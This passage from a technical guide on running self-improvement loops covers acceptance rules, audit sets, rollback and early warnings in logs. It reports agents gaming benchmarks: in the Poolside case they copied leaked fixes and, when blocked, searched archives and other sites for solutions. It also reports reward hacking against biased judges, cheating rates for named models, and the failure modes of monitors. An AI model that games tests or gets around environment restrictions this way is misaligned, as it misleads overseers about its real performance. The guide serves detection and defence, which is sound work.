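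REUSE made so much progress with so few acceptances by first screening changes on a separate development set of 20,000 examples and sending only the survivors to the suite, one at a time. In a later set of runs, it used the suite only about four times per run. Fewer tests and a single candidate greatly lower the threshold for acceptance. For the third test after two acceptances, 13 wins without a loss are enough, instead of the 27 in the example above. Each acceptance also brought about 2.2 points, compared with 0.5 under greedy acceptance. When Sun and colleagues instead tested a candidate on the suite in every round, REUSE accepted only 1.0 change per run with 2,000 items.

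The proposers for the other rules also saw development scores, but those rules did not use the scores for screening. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the REUSE formula from that of screening, and an evenly split budget with the same screening might have done as well. Without screening, that budget also produced no false acceptances in about 230 changes across the two suite sizes, although it does not account for reuse.

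Gao and colleagues' main experiment falls between these two in scale. Their loops edited the software around two recent language models for 30 rounds, on HotpotQA, reading problems that involve arithmetic, and programming problems. They used 200 validation examples, 300 test examples and five seeds per setting. On average, 46% of the changes that greedy acceptance let through were false acceptances, compared with 3% for TRUST and about 1% for PACE. Two versions of SGM, an earlier method that limits the chance of any false acceptance in a run, together accepted three changes in the entire experiment.

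### Whole runs under different rules

Hu and Tang tested whether rules that prevent false acceptances produce better systems, as they would if false acceptances did serious harm. They compared greedy acceptance with three stricter rules, using eight seeds per setting, in the same planned experiment that measured how far small suites overstate gains. The table shows the true gain on held-out items after 20 rounds, in points.

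| Setting | Greedy | Select-then-confirm | Prior-based | 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC, 16 items | 13.7 | 15.8 | 12.4 | 6.3 |
| 7B, TREC, 16 items | 14.0 | 7.6 | 11.5 | 1.8 |
| 1.5B, Banking77, 16 items | −0.6 | −2.3 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K, 16 items | 1.5 | 1.1 | −4.3 | 0.0 |
| 1.5B, TREC, 64 items | 18.5 | 17.7 | 20.2 | 14.6 |
| 7B, TREC, 64 items | 19.8 | 15.9 | 15.8 | 13.6 |
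| 1.5B, Banking77, 64 items | 0.0 | −1.1 | −1.7 | −0.2 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K, 64 items | −1.1 | 1.9 | −1.9 | 2.7 |

None of the stricter rules beat greedy acceptance overall. With 16 items, the prior-based rule finished 2.1 points behind on average (95% interval −4.3 to +0.1) and select-then-confirm 1.6 points behind, a gap that chance could explain. The prior-based rule did worst on GSM8K, where its prior came from a single pilot run. The 5% test fell furthest behind greedy acceptance where there was the most room for improvement. On TREC with 16 items, it accepted three changes in 16 runs, while greedy acceptance accepted 41.

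The same rules looked better when Hu and Tang judged single decisions on fresh items. With 16 items, the prior-based rule beat greedy acceptance by 0.77 points per decision, mostly because it accepted fewer changes. It accepted a candidate in 8% of decisions, compared with 44% for greedy acceptance, and more than half of the changes it accepted were still harmful. With 128 items, its advantage shrank to 0.08 points.

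Hu and Tang did not test the published form of PACE over whole runs, and they did not test REUSE at all. They did try a related betting test in exploratory runs on TREC, with three seeds. With 16 items, it accepted no changes and gained nothing, while greedy acceptance gained 15.8 points. With 64 items, it accepted 3 changes and gained 16.0 points, while greedy acceptance accepted 13 and gained 17.8.

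### Why the studies seem to disagree

Much of the disagreement disappears when we compare final performance instead of false acceptances. Greedy acceptance matched REUSE on Covertype. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, greedy acceptance gained 23.6 points on average, compared with 22.4 for PACE and 24.8 for TRUST, and it came first in two of the six settings. The stricter rules reliably reduce false acceptances, but in most of these experiments they led to little or no extra progress.

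Counting false acceptances is a poor way to measure harm because it gives a loss of a tenth of a point the same weight as a loss of ten points. In Hu and Tang's greedy runs, the share of accepted changes that were measured as harmful was 28% with 16 test items, 31% with 64 and 33% with 256. With a larger suite, the loop accepted more changes with tiny effects, good and bad. But as the suite grew, the share of accepted changes that lost at least 1.8 points fell from 19% to 11%, and the final gains on TREC rose.

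Suite size also determines whether a strict rule can work. To accept a change, PACE needs at least eight more wins than losses, which is half of a 16-item suite. On Covertype, with 2,000 items, an evenly split budget gained a third as much as greedy acceptance, but with 10,000 it gained nearly as much.

The choice of rule also depends on the gains available. ZayxShawn's planted improvement was so large that 40 questions were plenty to confirm it, and once a loop had found it, no other change was worth accepting. A strict rule suits that situation. On TREC, good rewrites often added 5 to 10 points, which a 16-item suite can't reliably distinguish from luck, so a strict rule has to reject them.

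The table shows this tradeoff in the earlier worked example, where 10 of 100 proposals are helpful and each proposal is tested on a fresh suite. It gives the total true effect of the changes that each rule accepts.

| Rule | 100 items | 300 items | 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy acceptance | −33 points | −7 | +15 |
| Best prior-based threshold | +1 | +8 | +18 |
| 5% test | +1 | +5 | +13 |
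| Evenly split 5% budget | +0.1 | +0.3 | +2 |

With 100 items, greedy acceptance does severe damage, and using any other rule is roughly equivalent to stopping. With 1,000 items, greedy acceptance beats the 5% test because it accepts nearly all the helpful changes, and the few harmful ones it accepts do less damage than the test does by rejecting helpful ones. Splitting the budget gives up most of the available progress at every size shown.

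Real greedy loops do better than the first column suggests, probably because lock-in on a reused suite already blocks many harmful changes. Adding a formal test may then make the loop too cautious. This would explain why Hu and Tang's rules helped with isolated decisions but not with whole runs, although Hu and Tang did not isolate the mechanism.

Strict rules helped in two cases. ZayxShawn's smallest model had no large gain available and got worse under greedy acceptance. On HotpotQA in Gao and colleagues' experiment, TRUST gained 11.6 points with one model and 27.7 with the other, compared with 7.9 and 20.7 for greedy acceptance. Gao and colleagues also measured the largest fall in true performance at any point during a run, which averaged 5.0 points under greedy acceptance and 0.05 under TRUST. This difference matters to a team that deploys each new version immediately.

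### Matching the rule to the job

When the starting system is crude and changes are easy to undo, greedy acceptance is the sensible choice. The first improvements tend to be large, and a strict rule with a small test suite would reject many of them. Spending money on more tests will probably help more than a cleverer rule. On TREC, going from 16 to 256 items added 6 to 10 points to the final gain, far more than any of the stricter rules did.

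A mature system needs more care, since few proposals help and many do harm. If a pilot on the same task confirms this pattern and the suite has fewer than a few hundred items, a prior-based threshold is worth trying. Without such a pilot, a plain 5% test is the safer default, because a threshold calibrated on a different task did no better in Hu and Tang's single-decision results. This advice is based on single decisions and arithmetic, and the evidence from whole runs doesn't yet support it.

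PACE suits loops where each test run is expensive and only large gains matter, since it can stop testing as soon as the evidence is clear. ZayxShawn advises against it when the expected gains are tiny and missing one would be worse than keeping a change that doesn't help. The test items should be in a new random order each time, because the order can determine the result.

With several thousand items, a 5% paired test is a good compromise. On Covertype with 10,000 items, it accepted 8 changes per run, compared with 14 for greedy acceptance, and reached the same final gain. Fewer changes leave less code or prompt text for people to read and maintain.

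REUSE is for runs where a false acceptance would be hard to reverse, or where people outside the team must rely on the record. The team must fix the error level and how it divides the budget before the first test. It should expect the certified improvement to be modest. In ten runs with 2,000 items, REUSE could certify an average of 0.7 points when the true gain was 6.4.

Screening candidates on a development set first is close to essential with this rule. If two versions differ on 10% of items, REUSE needs about 8,000 items at round 10 of the earlier example to have a 50% chance of accepting a true gain of 2 points. If screening cuts the run to three tests of one candidate each, the third test needs about 3,200 items for the same chance.

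## Keeping an audit set and acting on the gap

Whichever acceptance rule a loop uses, it measures its reported gain on the same tests it used to select changes. An audit set gives an independent estimate of the gain, and the difference between the two estimates is the overstatement. This difference is fairly easy to measure but harder to act on, because every decision based on the audit set makes it a little less independent and more like a second set of tests for selecting changes.

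### Setting up the audit

1. Draw the audit items at random from the same pool as the selection suite, before the first round. Keep related items, such as several questions about one document, on the same side of the split. Check for duplicate text as well as duplicate ID numbers. Hu and Tang separated their items by ID and later found 12 held-out TREC questions whose exact text also appeared among the items open to the loops. Removing them did not change the main results, but 12 duplicates would matter more in an audit of 100 items than in one of 600.
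2. Store the items, transcripts and failures where neither the proposer nor the system can read them. Wahi freezes the split for the whole run and takes only one number, the pass rate, from the held-out cases. *AgentAssemble* (2026) describes a loop for agents that assemble 3D objects, in which a check after every round searches all the agents' transcripts for the locations of the answer files.
3. Fix the rounds for the audits in advance, for example rounds 10, 20, 40, 70 and 100. A team that audits whenever the suite's score jumps will tend to catch versions that were lucky on the suite, which makes the gap look larger than usual.
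4. Score the starting version and the current version on the same audit items, and calculate the paired gain. If answers vary between runs, run each item several times, but calculate the standard error across items. *AgentAssemble* runs 40 objects three times each and bases its standard error on the 40 differences, because the 120 runs are not independent tests. Rerunning the starting version occasionally also shows whether the model service or the test software has changed.
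5. Plot the suite's gain and the audit's gain on the same axes, with a 95% interval around each. The usual interval around the suite's gain ignores the effect of choosing the winner, so only the audit's interval is a fair guide to true progress.

Audits take few test runs because they happen rarely. A loop that tests 100 candidates on 100 items makes 10,000 runs. Scoring the starting version and then running five audits, each on 200 items, adds 1,200. It is usually harder to find enough good test items.

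### How many items it takes

Suppose the score rises 12 points on the test suite but only 1 point on the audit set. If the starting and current versions get different results on 15% of the audit items, the standard error of the audit gain is about √(0.15/n), where n is the number of audit items.

| Audit items | Standard error | 95% interval for the true gain | What may be concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
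| 50 | 5.5 points | −10 to +12 | Very little |
| 200 | 2.7 | −4 to +6 | The gain is well below 12 points, and may be a loss |
| 800 | 1.4 | −2 to +4 | Any gain is probably below 4 points |
| 5,800 | 0.5 | 0 to +2 | There is probably a small gain |

With 200 items, the team should stop quoting the 12-point gain, because close to half of it, or more, is probably false. But it still can't tell whether the current version is better than the original. With 800 items, it can tell that at least two-thirds of the reported gain is probably false and that any harm is likely to be small. Confirming a one-point gain would take thousands of items, which is seldom worthwhile.

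A large real gain is much easier to confirm. If the audit had shown 11 points, 200 items would give an interval of about 6 to 16. A team can therefore base the size of its audit set on the smallest difference that would change its decision. For an interval of plus or minus h, it needs n = q·(1.96/h)² items, where q is the discordant share. If q is 15%, an interval of plus or minus 3 points requires 640 items.

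Even a small audit helps when the selection suite is tiny. Hu and Tang estimated the gain after 19 rounds in two ways, once from the selection suite and once from separate audit items. The table gives each estimate's root-mean-square error, a measure of typical error that gives large misses extra weight.

| Source of the estimate | Extra test runs | 16-item suite | 64-item suite | 256-item suite |
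|---|---|---|---|---|
| The loop's own suite | 0 | 15.5 points | 9.0 | 4.7 |
| Audit of 16 items | 32 | 10.7 | 11.9 | 12.3 |
| Audit of 64 items | 128 | 5.7 | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| Audit of 128 items | 256 | 4.4 | 4.9 | 5.1 |

For loops with 16-item suites, 64 audit items cut the error from 15.5 to 5.7 points and removed the average overstatement of 10.8 points. The audit took a tenth as many runs as the loop had budgeted for scoring candidates. However, the average true gain in these loops was only 6.2 points, so an error of 5.7 points is too large for judging a single run. For loops with 256-item suites, the 64-item audit was less accurate than the loop's own score because there was little bias to remove and the small audit added noise. An audit set should therefore be at least as large as the selection suite if enough items are available.

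### Audits with a handful of cases

Wahi's largest suite had 100 cases, of which 81 went to the loop and 19 to the held-out set. One round of optimisation raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the loop's cases and 10.5 on the held-out ones. Wahi argues that such similar gains are unlikely to be a coincidence, and calls this the only result in the project that supports a claim that the improvements generalise.

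That seems too confident. With 19 cases, each case is worth 5.3 points, so a gain of 10.5 points is a net gain of two cases. Even if the new prompt did better on two cases and worse on none, the standard error would be 7 points and the 95% interval would run from about −3 to +24, which is consistent with either a real gain or no gain.

The other held-out sets had four to eight cases, so each case was worth 12 to 25 points. Wahi describes these sets as useful only for detecting gross failure, and skips the held-out set for suites of fewer than 20 cases. Wahi's loop also raises an overfitting warning whenever the training score rises and the held-out score does not. With eight held-out cases, if 10% of cases switch between pass and fail after a change, the warning would follow about 69% of real 2-point improvements, mostly because no held-out case switched. With 200 cases, the false-alarm rate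 would still be 22%. It is better to apply the warning to the total gain over many rounds than to each change.

The result also depends on which items are held out. *Regimes* (2026) reports a loop tested on LongMemEval-S, a benchmark of memory over long conversations. In one run, the loop gained 0.18 on the examples it had used but only 0.04 on held-out ones. Across five random splits of the data, the held-out gain was between 0.05 and 0.10 in four cases and near zero in the fifth. A team with only one small split could have concluded either that the loop helped or that it had almost no effect.

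### Finding the cause of a gap

A large gap does not by itself show that the loop has exploited its tests. If the 12-point gain came from testing 100 candidates on 100 items, the null formula gives an expected false gain of about 7 points at 15% discordance, with a standard deviation of about 3. An 11-point gap is then only slightly larger than luck would produce, and the remedy is a bigger suite. With 1,000 items, luck would account for only about 2 points, and the team should look for fitting, exploits or a biased grader.

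Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Keep or Roll Back?*, offer a way to narrow down the cause when the selection grader is fallible but a more reliable one exists. They divide the overstatement into two parts:

overstatement = judge error + transfer gap

*Judge error* is the difference between the suite gain measured by the loop's grader and the gain measured by a reliable grader on the same items. The *transfer gap* is the difference between that reliably graded gain and the gain on the audit set. Suppose regrading the suite's answers reduces the 12-point gain to 9, while the audit gain is 1. Judge error is then 3 points and the transfer gap is 8, so most of the 11-point difference would remain even with a better grader.

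Huang and colleagues found both kinds of error in loops that retrained robot-control models. In a simulated task where a robot arm put objects in a basket, the loop's success classifier accepted 65 of one version's 196 failures as successes. Some of these ended with the object held at the edge of the basket, which looked like success. In simulated driving, models that started from a published version scored 0.05 to 0.06 higher (on a 0-to-1 scale) on the loop's own evaluation images, but 0.08 to 0.11 lower in a city the loop had never used. Even a perfect judge of the loop's own images would have kept 8 of the 15 versions.

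The same models also lost 0.04 to 0.06 on new recordings from the training cities, so about 70% of the drop seen in the unfamiliar city appeared without any change of city. An audit drawn from familiar conditions would have detected most of this problem. To measure the rest, a team needs a separate group of audit items from the conditions it expects later, and a separate interval for that group.

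### When the audit shares its grader's mistakes

New items do not help if the audit's grader makes the same mistakes as the selection grader. Chen and colleagues express this with the systematic error b from the earlier breakdown of a score:

expected audited gain − expected true gain = λ · (b of the final version − b of the starting version)

The right-hand side uses expected values, and λ measures how much of the selection grader's bias the audit grader shares. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if the audit uses the same judge in the same way.

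Suppose the true gain is 1 point, but the new version's answers appeal to the judge in ways that add another 10. An audit with the same judge will show a gain of 11 points on average. With λ at 0.5, it will show 6. A larger audit narrows the interval without removing this bias. With 800 items, 15% of them discordant, the interval around 6 would be about 3 to 9, which excludes the true gain of 1.

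Using a judge from another company does not guarantee a low λ. In Zhou's self-play experiment, a three-judge panel's acceptance of wrong answers rose about 40% as much as the training judge's, which suggests a λ of roughly 0.4. Huang and colleagues tried five ready-made judges on the robot-arm recordings. Three of them accepted more of the batch of 196 failures than the loop's own classifier did. The largest judge accepted few failures but also rejected almost a third of the true successes.

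Estimating λ requires a reference grader whose errors are unrelated to the selection judge's bias. Chen and colleagues suggest an executable check, a panel of experts with measured agreement, or a fixed set of labelled answers. The team applies this grader to answers from the starting and final versions, then compares how much the selection judge and the audit judge each overstate the gain. If the selection judge overstates it by 10 points and the audit judge by 5, λ is about 0.5. The reference grades are a better audit than the audit judge's grades, so λ is mainly useful for deciding whether the cheaper audit judge is good enough for later rounds.

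### What each decision costs

An audit is unbiased as long as its results do not affect which version the team keeps. Once they do, the audit is also subject to the winner's curse. Chen and colleagues make this point about choosing a version by its score on the final benchmark.

Suppose a team audits ten equally good versions on 200 items and keeps the highest scorer. If, for any two versions, one is right and the other wrong on 15% of items, each version's score has an independent standard error of 1.9 points. The highest of ten scores is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the winner's audit score is about 3 points too high. With 800 items, the bias is about 1.5 points.

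Using the audit only to stop a bad run preserves much more of its value than using it to approve every change. Ten accept-or-reject decisions have 1,024 possible histories, but ten opportunities to stop the run have only 11, because the run can stop only once. With 800 pass/fail items, the counting argument for limited feedback gives a worst-case error of 8.1 points for the accept-or-reject decisions and 6.2 for the stopping decisions, compared with 4.8 for a single version fixed in advance.

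*Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference. Language models wrote programs that played Atari games, along with their own tests for those programs. A hidden check compared each new program with the current one and returned only "accept" or "reject". Because this check decided which changes were kept, it was a hidden selection suite, and the researchers measured true performance on a separate set of games. In one run of Breakout, a change raised the hidden check's score from 12.7 to 14.2 while true performance fell from 17.6 to 13.8.

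Guo and colleagues also tried showing the hidden check's scores to the models. Final performance was lower for five of the six models and unchanged for the sixth. They ran each model only three times per condition, and results varied widely between runs, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Several precautions make an audit last longer:

- Look rarely, on the fixed schedule, and write down beforehand what each result will trigger. Repeated looks need a stricter test. When Huang and colleagues checked an ordinary interval after every ten driving recordings, it approved 5.9% of worthless changes, although its nominal rate was 2.5%.
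- Count decisions made by people. Rewriting the proposer's instructions after a bad audit, or abandoning one run and starting another, also uses the audit to choose.
- Replace items after they have influenced several decisions. The old ones can move to the selection suite or the proposer's examples. Score both the starting and the current version on the new items, since they may be easier or harder than the old ones. Huang and colleagues go further in their robot-arm loops and draw a different set of test conditions for every round.

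The reusable holdout automates this kind of rationing for teams with very large test sets.

### When to stop and when to roll back

The latest version of a system is often not its best. In *RSIBench-Data*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) had four AI agents design training data for a fixed language model. Each agent worked on six benchmarks, for 24 searches in all. In 23 of them, the agent continued after reaching its best score. The final attempt scored lower than the best in 18 of those 23 (78%) and equalled it in the other five.

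This is weaker evidence of decline than it sounds. Attempts made after a search's best one could only match it or fall short. The searches had a median of 4.5 valid attempts. If all the attempts in a search of that length were equally good and came in random order, the last would fall short of the best about 78% of the time, ignoring ties. The finding also concerns each agent's last attempt, not the version it submitted. It does show that a loop should store its earlier versions and be able to return to them.

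Those scores were noisy too. Meng and colleagues reran the chosen versions on the same tasks for three of the benchmarks, and the new scores differed from the old by 3.9 points on average. One score fell from 64% to 52%, and another rose from 48% to 53%. A single drop after a peak is therefore a poor reason to roll back.

Stopping as soon as progress pauses would save money but lose some large gains. On one benchmark of terminal tasks, the agents each spent another $24 to $97 after their best attempt without improving on it. But on a mathematics benchmark, one agent scored below 15% on eight valid attempts and then jumped to 55%. Stopping after five attempts without progress could have missed that improvement.

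A workable rule keeps one audited version as a *fallback*, beginning with the starting version. With five scheduled audits, a 1% error rate for each limits the chance of a false rollback to about 5% over the run. The margin is then 2.33 standard errors, or 3.2 points with 800 items and 6.4 with 200, again assuming 15% discordance. At each audit, the team compares the current version with the fallback on the same items:

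| Audit result | Action |
|---|---|
| Better by more than the margin | Make the current version the new fallback |
| Worse by more than the margin | Return to the fallback |
| Anything in between | Continue, but keep the old fallback |
| A gap too large for luck to explain | Pause the loop and inspect the tests |

Keeping the old fallback after an unclear result prevents small losses from adding up unnoticed. A result close to the margin is worth retesting. *AgentAssemble* gives borderline candidates and the current champion three more sessions per object before deciding. The run should stop after two rollbacks, or after a set number of audits without a new fallback. The team should choose that number in advance, based on what further rounds cost and how valuable a late breakthrough would be.

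A rollback has to restore everything the loop changed, including memory, tools and any tests it wrote. The next round then starts from the restored version, and the proposer is told at most that the loop rejected the later one.

Rollback helped in Guo and colleagues' experiments. In a small comparison on Breakout with four models and equal numbers of proposals, runs without protection ended an average of 6.9 game points below their best true performance. Runs with the hidden check and rollback ended 0.4 points below. But runs with rollback based on the agents' own tests ended only 0.5 points below, so most of this benefit came from being able to return to an older version.

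The agents' own tests happened to be adequate there, but a loop's own scores can be a bad guide to which version to restore. When Huang and colleagues replayed their driving runs and restored the version with the highest score the loop had reported, all eight versions that this rule kept were worse than the ones they replaced.

If a run ends with an unclear result, the choice of which version to keep depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Huang and colleagues reject any version that their test does not show to be better. On 71 pairs of driving models whose true difference was known and not close to zero, the test accepted 11 of 12 real gains and none of the 59 losses. But in another loop, it left all 21 later versions undecided, with true changes between −0.004 and +0.017, so rejecting them gave up some small improvements. Guo and colleagues do the opposite and keep a version unless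 it is clearly worse. Returning to the fallback suits a system where failures are serious, while keeping the latest version is reasonable for a prototype.

### Choosing the best version requires another set

A team that has audited several versions can sensibly release the one with the highest audit score, but that score will tend to overstate the gain because of the winner's curse. In the example with ten versions and 200 items, a true gain of 1 point would be reported as about 4.

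*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using separate data for training, search and final selection. Its agents compete in Kaggle machine-learning contests. They train on 80% of the labelled data, the search scores candidates on a hidden 10%, and a different hidden 10% determines which candidate to submit. The contest's test set then measures the result.

The choice of final version can matter a great deal. Hambardzumyan and colleagues cite earlier work in which choosing the submission by its test score instead of its validation score raised the share of contests where the agent won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. Some of that increase is a winner's curse, because the same test scores picked the submission and decided the medal. Based on their own experiments, they attribute the apparent overfitting in earlier work mainly to noisy evaluation, not to agents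 memorising the data. Consistent hidden scoring may therefore recover some of the lost performance before a team needs more elaborate protection.

For an improvement loop, the team should seal the extra set before the run and choose its size with the same calculation used for the audit set. The team opens it once, after choosing the version to release, and scores both that version and the starting one. If the result is disappointing and the team picks another version, the sealed set has become part of the selection, and a new estimate requires new items. A team that only wants to pick a version, and won't report how much it improved, can skip the sealed set and add those items to the audit set.

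## Reading the logs for early warnings

A loop may go through dozens of candidates between two scheduled audits, and an exploit it accepts early can affect every later candidate. Checking the loop's logs can reveal some failures sooner, takes little work, and doesn't use up audit items. No single signal in the logs is reliable enough to justify a rollback, but each is a reason to pause and investigate.

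### More acceptances than luck would produce

In a null run, where no change can help, acceptances become rarer as luck raises the incumbent's score. The first 50 proposals produce about 3.5 acceptances on average, and the next 50 produce 0.7. Luck alone would produce three or more in the second 50 about 3% of the time, so a cluster of late acceptances is worth investigating.

The cluster may come from real progress. It may also mean that the loop is fitting its test items, exploiting a flaw, or rescoring the incumbent every round, when the null count assumes that the incumbent keeps its original score. A run with a low count can still have failed, because one accepted exploit is enough to ruin it.

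*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) measured how well the number of kept changes separates honest runs from dishonest ones. Seven agents improved prediction programs in a keep-or-discard loop. Each task had a planted shortcut that raised the public score but failed on hidden data, and model judges found that agents used it in 57% of runs. Among runs of the same agent under the same conditions, a run that used the shortcut had kept more changes than an honest one about 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The judges could see the logs, which may have influenced their labels. At best, a team can use the count to decide which runs to inspect first.

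### A sudden jump: the Poolside case

One Monday, staff at Poolside, a company that builds coding models, found that the SWE-Bench Pro score of a Laguna M.1 training run had risen 20% over the weekend, to about 64%. That would have put the model first on the leaderboard, above much larger models. Adams, Patankar and Martin write in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that the team immediately suspected an exploit because other benchmarks did not show the rise.

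The cause was a flaw in the test environment. The task images still contained each project's later history, including the developers' fix for the bug, so the agent could search for the fix and copy it. Poolside removed the history.

After that repair, the team read transcripts and found that the exploit they had fixed was the shallowest of several. Agents also tried to download the project from GitHub. Blocking GitHub was awkward because the test software needed it to install dependencies, and agents have legitimate reasons to read other projects' code. With GitHub blocked, agents searched web archives, package registries and another code-hosting site for copies of the solution. Some of these attempts failed, but Adams and colleagues concluded that no repair to the environment could block every route to the solution while agents had network access.

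Poolside then added a sentence to the prompts that forbade copying known solutions, which reduced the cheating but did not end it. The team also began building model judges for known exploits, reviewing samples continuously and logging network requests. The same leak would raise a candidate's score in a keep-or-discard loop, although Poolside was training a model rather than editing one.

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu et al., 2026) also reports that blocking a recorded exploit can leave the answer reachable by another route. After a repair, the team replays the old exploit, runs fresh attempts and examines every new pass. A loop should run the same checks before it resumes.

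An alarm for sudden score jumps needs a threshold that chance gains rarely reach. If two versions get different results on 10 of 100 test items, the standard error of the gain is 3.2 points. With a threshold of three standard errors, or 9.5 points, chance will trigger the alarm in at most about 14% of runs that test 100 candidates no better than the current version. With four standard errors, or 12.6 points, that falls to about 0.3%. Large real improvements will also trigger the alarm, especially in the first few rounds, when a single rewrite can add 10 points. Self-critique after a jump has had mixed results, so a person or a separate monitor should read the transcripts of the newly passed items.

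The alarm will miss an exploit that wins only three or four tests. It will also miss one that the starting version already used, a possibility that *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) raises.

### A gain that related benchmarks do not show

Poolside's second clue was that the gain appeared on only one benchmark. Running another benchmark reveals this immediately, so it makes sense to run one after any large jump in score. The check gives false alarms, since a real improvement may help with only one kind of task. The gain is more suspicious when it doesn't appear on another benchmark that tests nearly the same skill.

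But benchmarks that are too similar may share the flaw. Adams and colleagues found the same leaked history in Multi-SWE-bench, and a smaller leak in SWE-bench Multilingual. If Poolside had compared its score only with those two, all three scores might have risen together. The best comparison tests the same skill with tasks that another team built using a different method.

A general benchmark can also miss the damage. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes training a small model to follow instructions, using a judge with a planted preference for self-praising answers. The model scored 23.7 on an instruction-following benchmark, compared with 33.3 after the same training without the planted preference. But it scored higher on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark graded by a model, with 10.5 compared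 with 8.5. The researchers suspect that Arena-Hard's grader favored the same style.

### Items that flip between pass and fail

A net gain of three tests can mean that three tests started passing and none started failing, or that 23 started passing and 20 started failing. The second pattern suggests that the change altered the system's behaviour widely and may have damaged something. This pattern is visible in the same round if the log records a result for each test.

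Some items' results flip even when the model hasn't changed, and the rate depends heavily on the items. On the 1,163 borderline problems that Xu and colleagues used, 18.9% flipped between evaluations of an unchanged model when each problem was judged on one answer, and 0.8% when it was judged on 128. A team can measure its own rate by running the test twice on the current model. If 8 items in 100 normally flip, an alarm set at 14 flips in 100 will go off by chance about 3% of the time.

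When a result flips between pass and fail but the output is nearly identical, the fault is probably in the tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a search during training for inconsistent grades on identical or very similar code, and for suspicious passes.

The flip count misses an exploit that makes failing items pass without making any passing items fail. Anyone reading the logs should therefore start with items that every earlier version failed and the new one passes.

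Comparing a passing run with a failing run of the same task often explains why the result changed. *Self-improving agents still need humans* (2026) describes how the team behind goose, a coding agent, does this using the transcripts and the grader's output. In one comparison, the passing run had looked at an image and the failing run had worked without viewing it, which revealed that goose's developers had accidentally deleted its tool for opening image files. A person then reviews several such failures and chooses a general fix, because an agent on its own might write a separate fix for each test.

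### Disagreement between two unlike graders

If a loop uses a model judge, a second grader of a different kind can reveal whether the system is learning to score well with that judge without giving better answers. The warning sign is a growing gap between their pass rates, since two graders rarely agree perfectly at the start. Suppose the judge passes 85% of the starting version's answers and the second grader passes 80%. If the figures later become 95% and 78%, the gap has grown from 5 points to 17.

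That 12-point growth is not conclusive. If the graders disagree on about 20% of answers, each gap measured on 100 answers has a standard error of about 4.5 points, and the change between two gaps has a standard error of up to 6.3 points. Measuring each gap on 400 answers would reduce that maximum to about 3.2 points.

In experiments by Wang and colleagues, the model began exploiting the planted preferences in six of eight settings, at points ranging from training step 68 to step 478. Exploitation tended to start later when the favoured feature rarely occurred in good answers early in training. Once it started, it spread quickly in five of the six settings. The exception was the setting that favoured a demanding output format, which the model could produce only 66% of the time even when asked.

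*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a weak training grader, which agreed with a reference panel on 76 to 82% of judgements, with a strong one, which agreed on 92%. With the weak grader, performance on an outside medical benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong grader, performance kept improving. On the training tasks, too, the weak grader diverged most clearly from the panel.

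This signal misses errors that both graders make, so an executable check or a person makes a better second grader than another language model. Harmless changes in style can cause false alarms, so someone should read the answers the graders disagree on before concluding that the loop has gone wrong.

### What the system did to pass

Reading transcripts can expose an exploit the first time it occurs, even if it raises the score by only one test. Luo and colleagues examined 3,810 passing transcripts and found that cheating varied widely between models. On SWE-Bench Pro, the share of tasks on which at least one passing attempt cheated was 24% for Claude Opus 4.7, 73% for Fable 5 and 11% for Fable 5.1. For OpenAI's models, it fell from 68% with GPT-5.6 Sol to zero with GPT-6 Astra. The models did not all have the same access to the internet and to project history, so these figures do not measure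 honesty alone.

Fable 5.1 also passed 13 fewer of the tasks than Fable 5, which had cheated on 12 of those 13. A change that stops the cheating can lower the score, so a greedy loop may reject it.

Teams use language models as monitors because nobody can read thousands of transcripts. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six inexpensive models on 5,021 examples from six datasets. The best was right 93% of the time and wrongly flagged 2% of honest examples, while the worst wrongly flagged 35%. Most improvement loops for agents produce long transcripts of tool use, which were harder to judge. On two datasets of such transcripts, four of the stronger monitors were right 76 to 83% of the time, compared with 88 to 96% on the rest.

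Monitors do better when they can compare transcripts. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested models on 517 synthetic coding transcripts, about half of them honest. Given one transcript at a time, the best model, GPT-5.2, scored 45% on a measure that combines missed exploits with false alarms, below the roughly 50% expected from random guessing. Given several at once, it scored 63%. Models identified edited tests fairly well but often missed leaked information and misuse of tools, where whether something counts as an exploit depends on what the task was meant to allow. They also tended to excuse an exploit if the user in the transcript had accepted the work.

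*hacktrace* (2026) gives another example of an average that hides a weakness. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, one detector caught 92% of shortcuts overall but only 71% where the agent could edit the tests.

Checks against people give mixed results:

- In *Hippo* (2026), a judge looked for lucky passes by web-browsing agents. It agreed with two annotators on 94% of the traces where they had reached the same clear verdict, and they confirmed 86 of its 94 flags.
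- In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026), two judges of whether a response was a hack matched the annotators in 48 of 60 comparisons.
- Prasad and colleagues' two judges agreed with each other on 94% of runs. On 25 cases chosen mostly for their difficulty, each matched the human verdict only 19 times.
- Two of Luo and colleagues' authors disagreed on 8 of 39 transcripts when sorting them into honest passes, cheating and other undeserved passes. Their automated judges matched all 31 on which the authors agreed, but that comparison leaves out the cases people found hard.

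A monitor's flag is more likely to be right when cheating is common. Suppose a monitor catches 70% of exploits and wrongly flags 3% of honest passes. If 10 of 1,000 passes are exploits, it will catch 7 and raise about 30 false alarms, so about a fifth of its flags will be right. If 300 are exploits, more than nine in ten of its flags will be right.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that a monitor's accuracy before training is also a poor guide to how well it will work on a system trained to satisfy it. The proposer should therefore not see the monitor's comments. People should also read a random sample of the passes that the monitor did not flag. If 10% of those passes are exploits, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one.

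### Exploits planted on purpose

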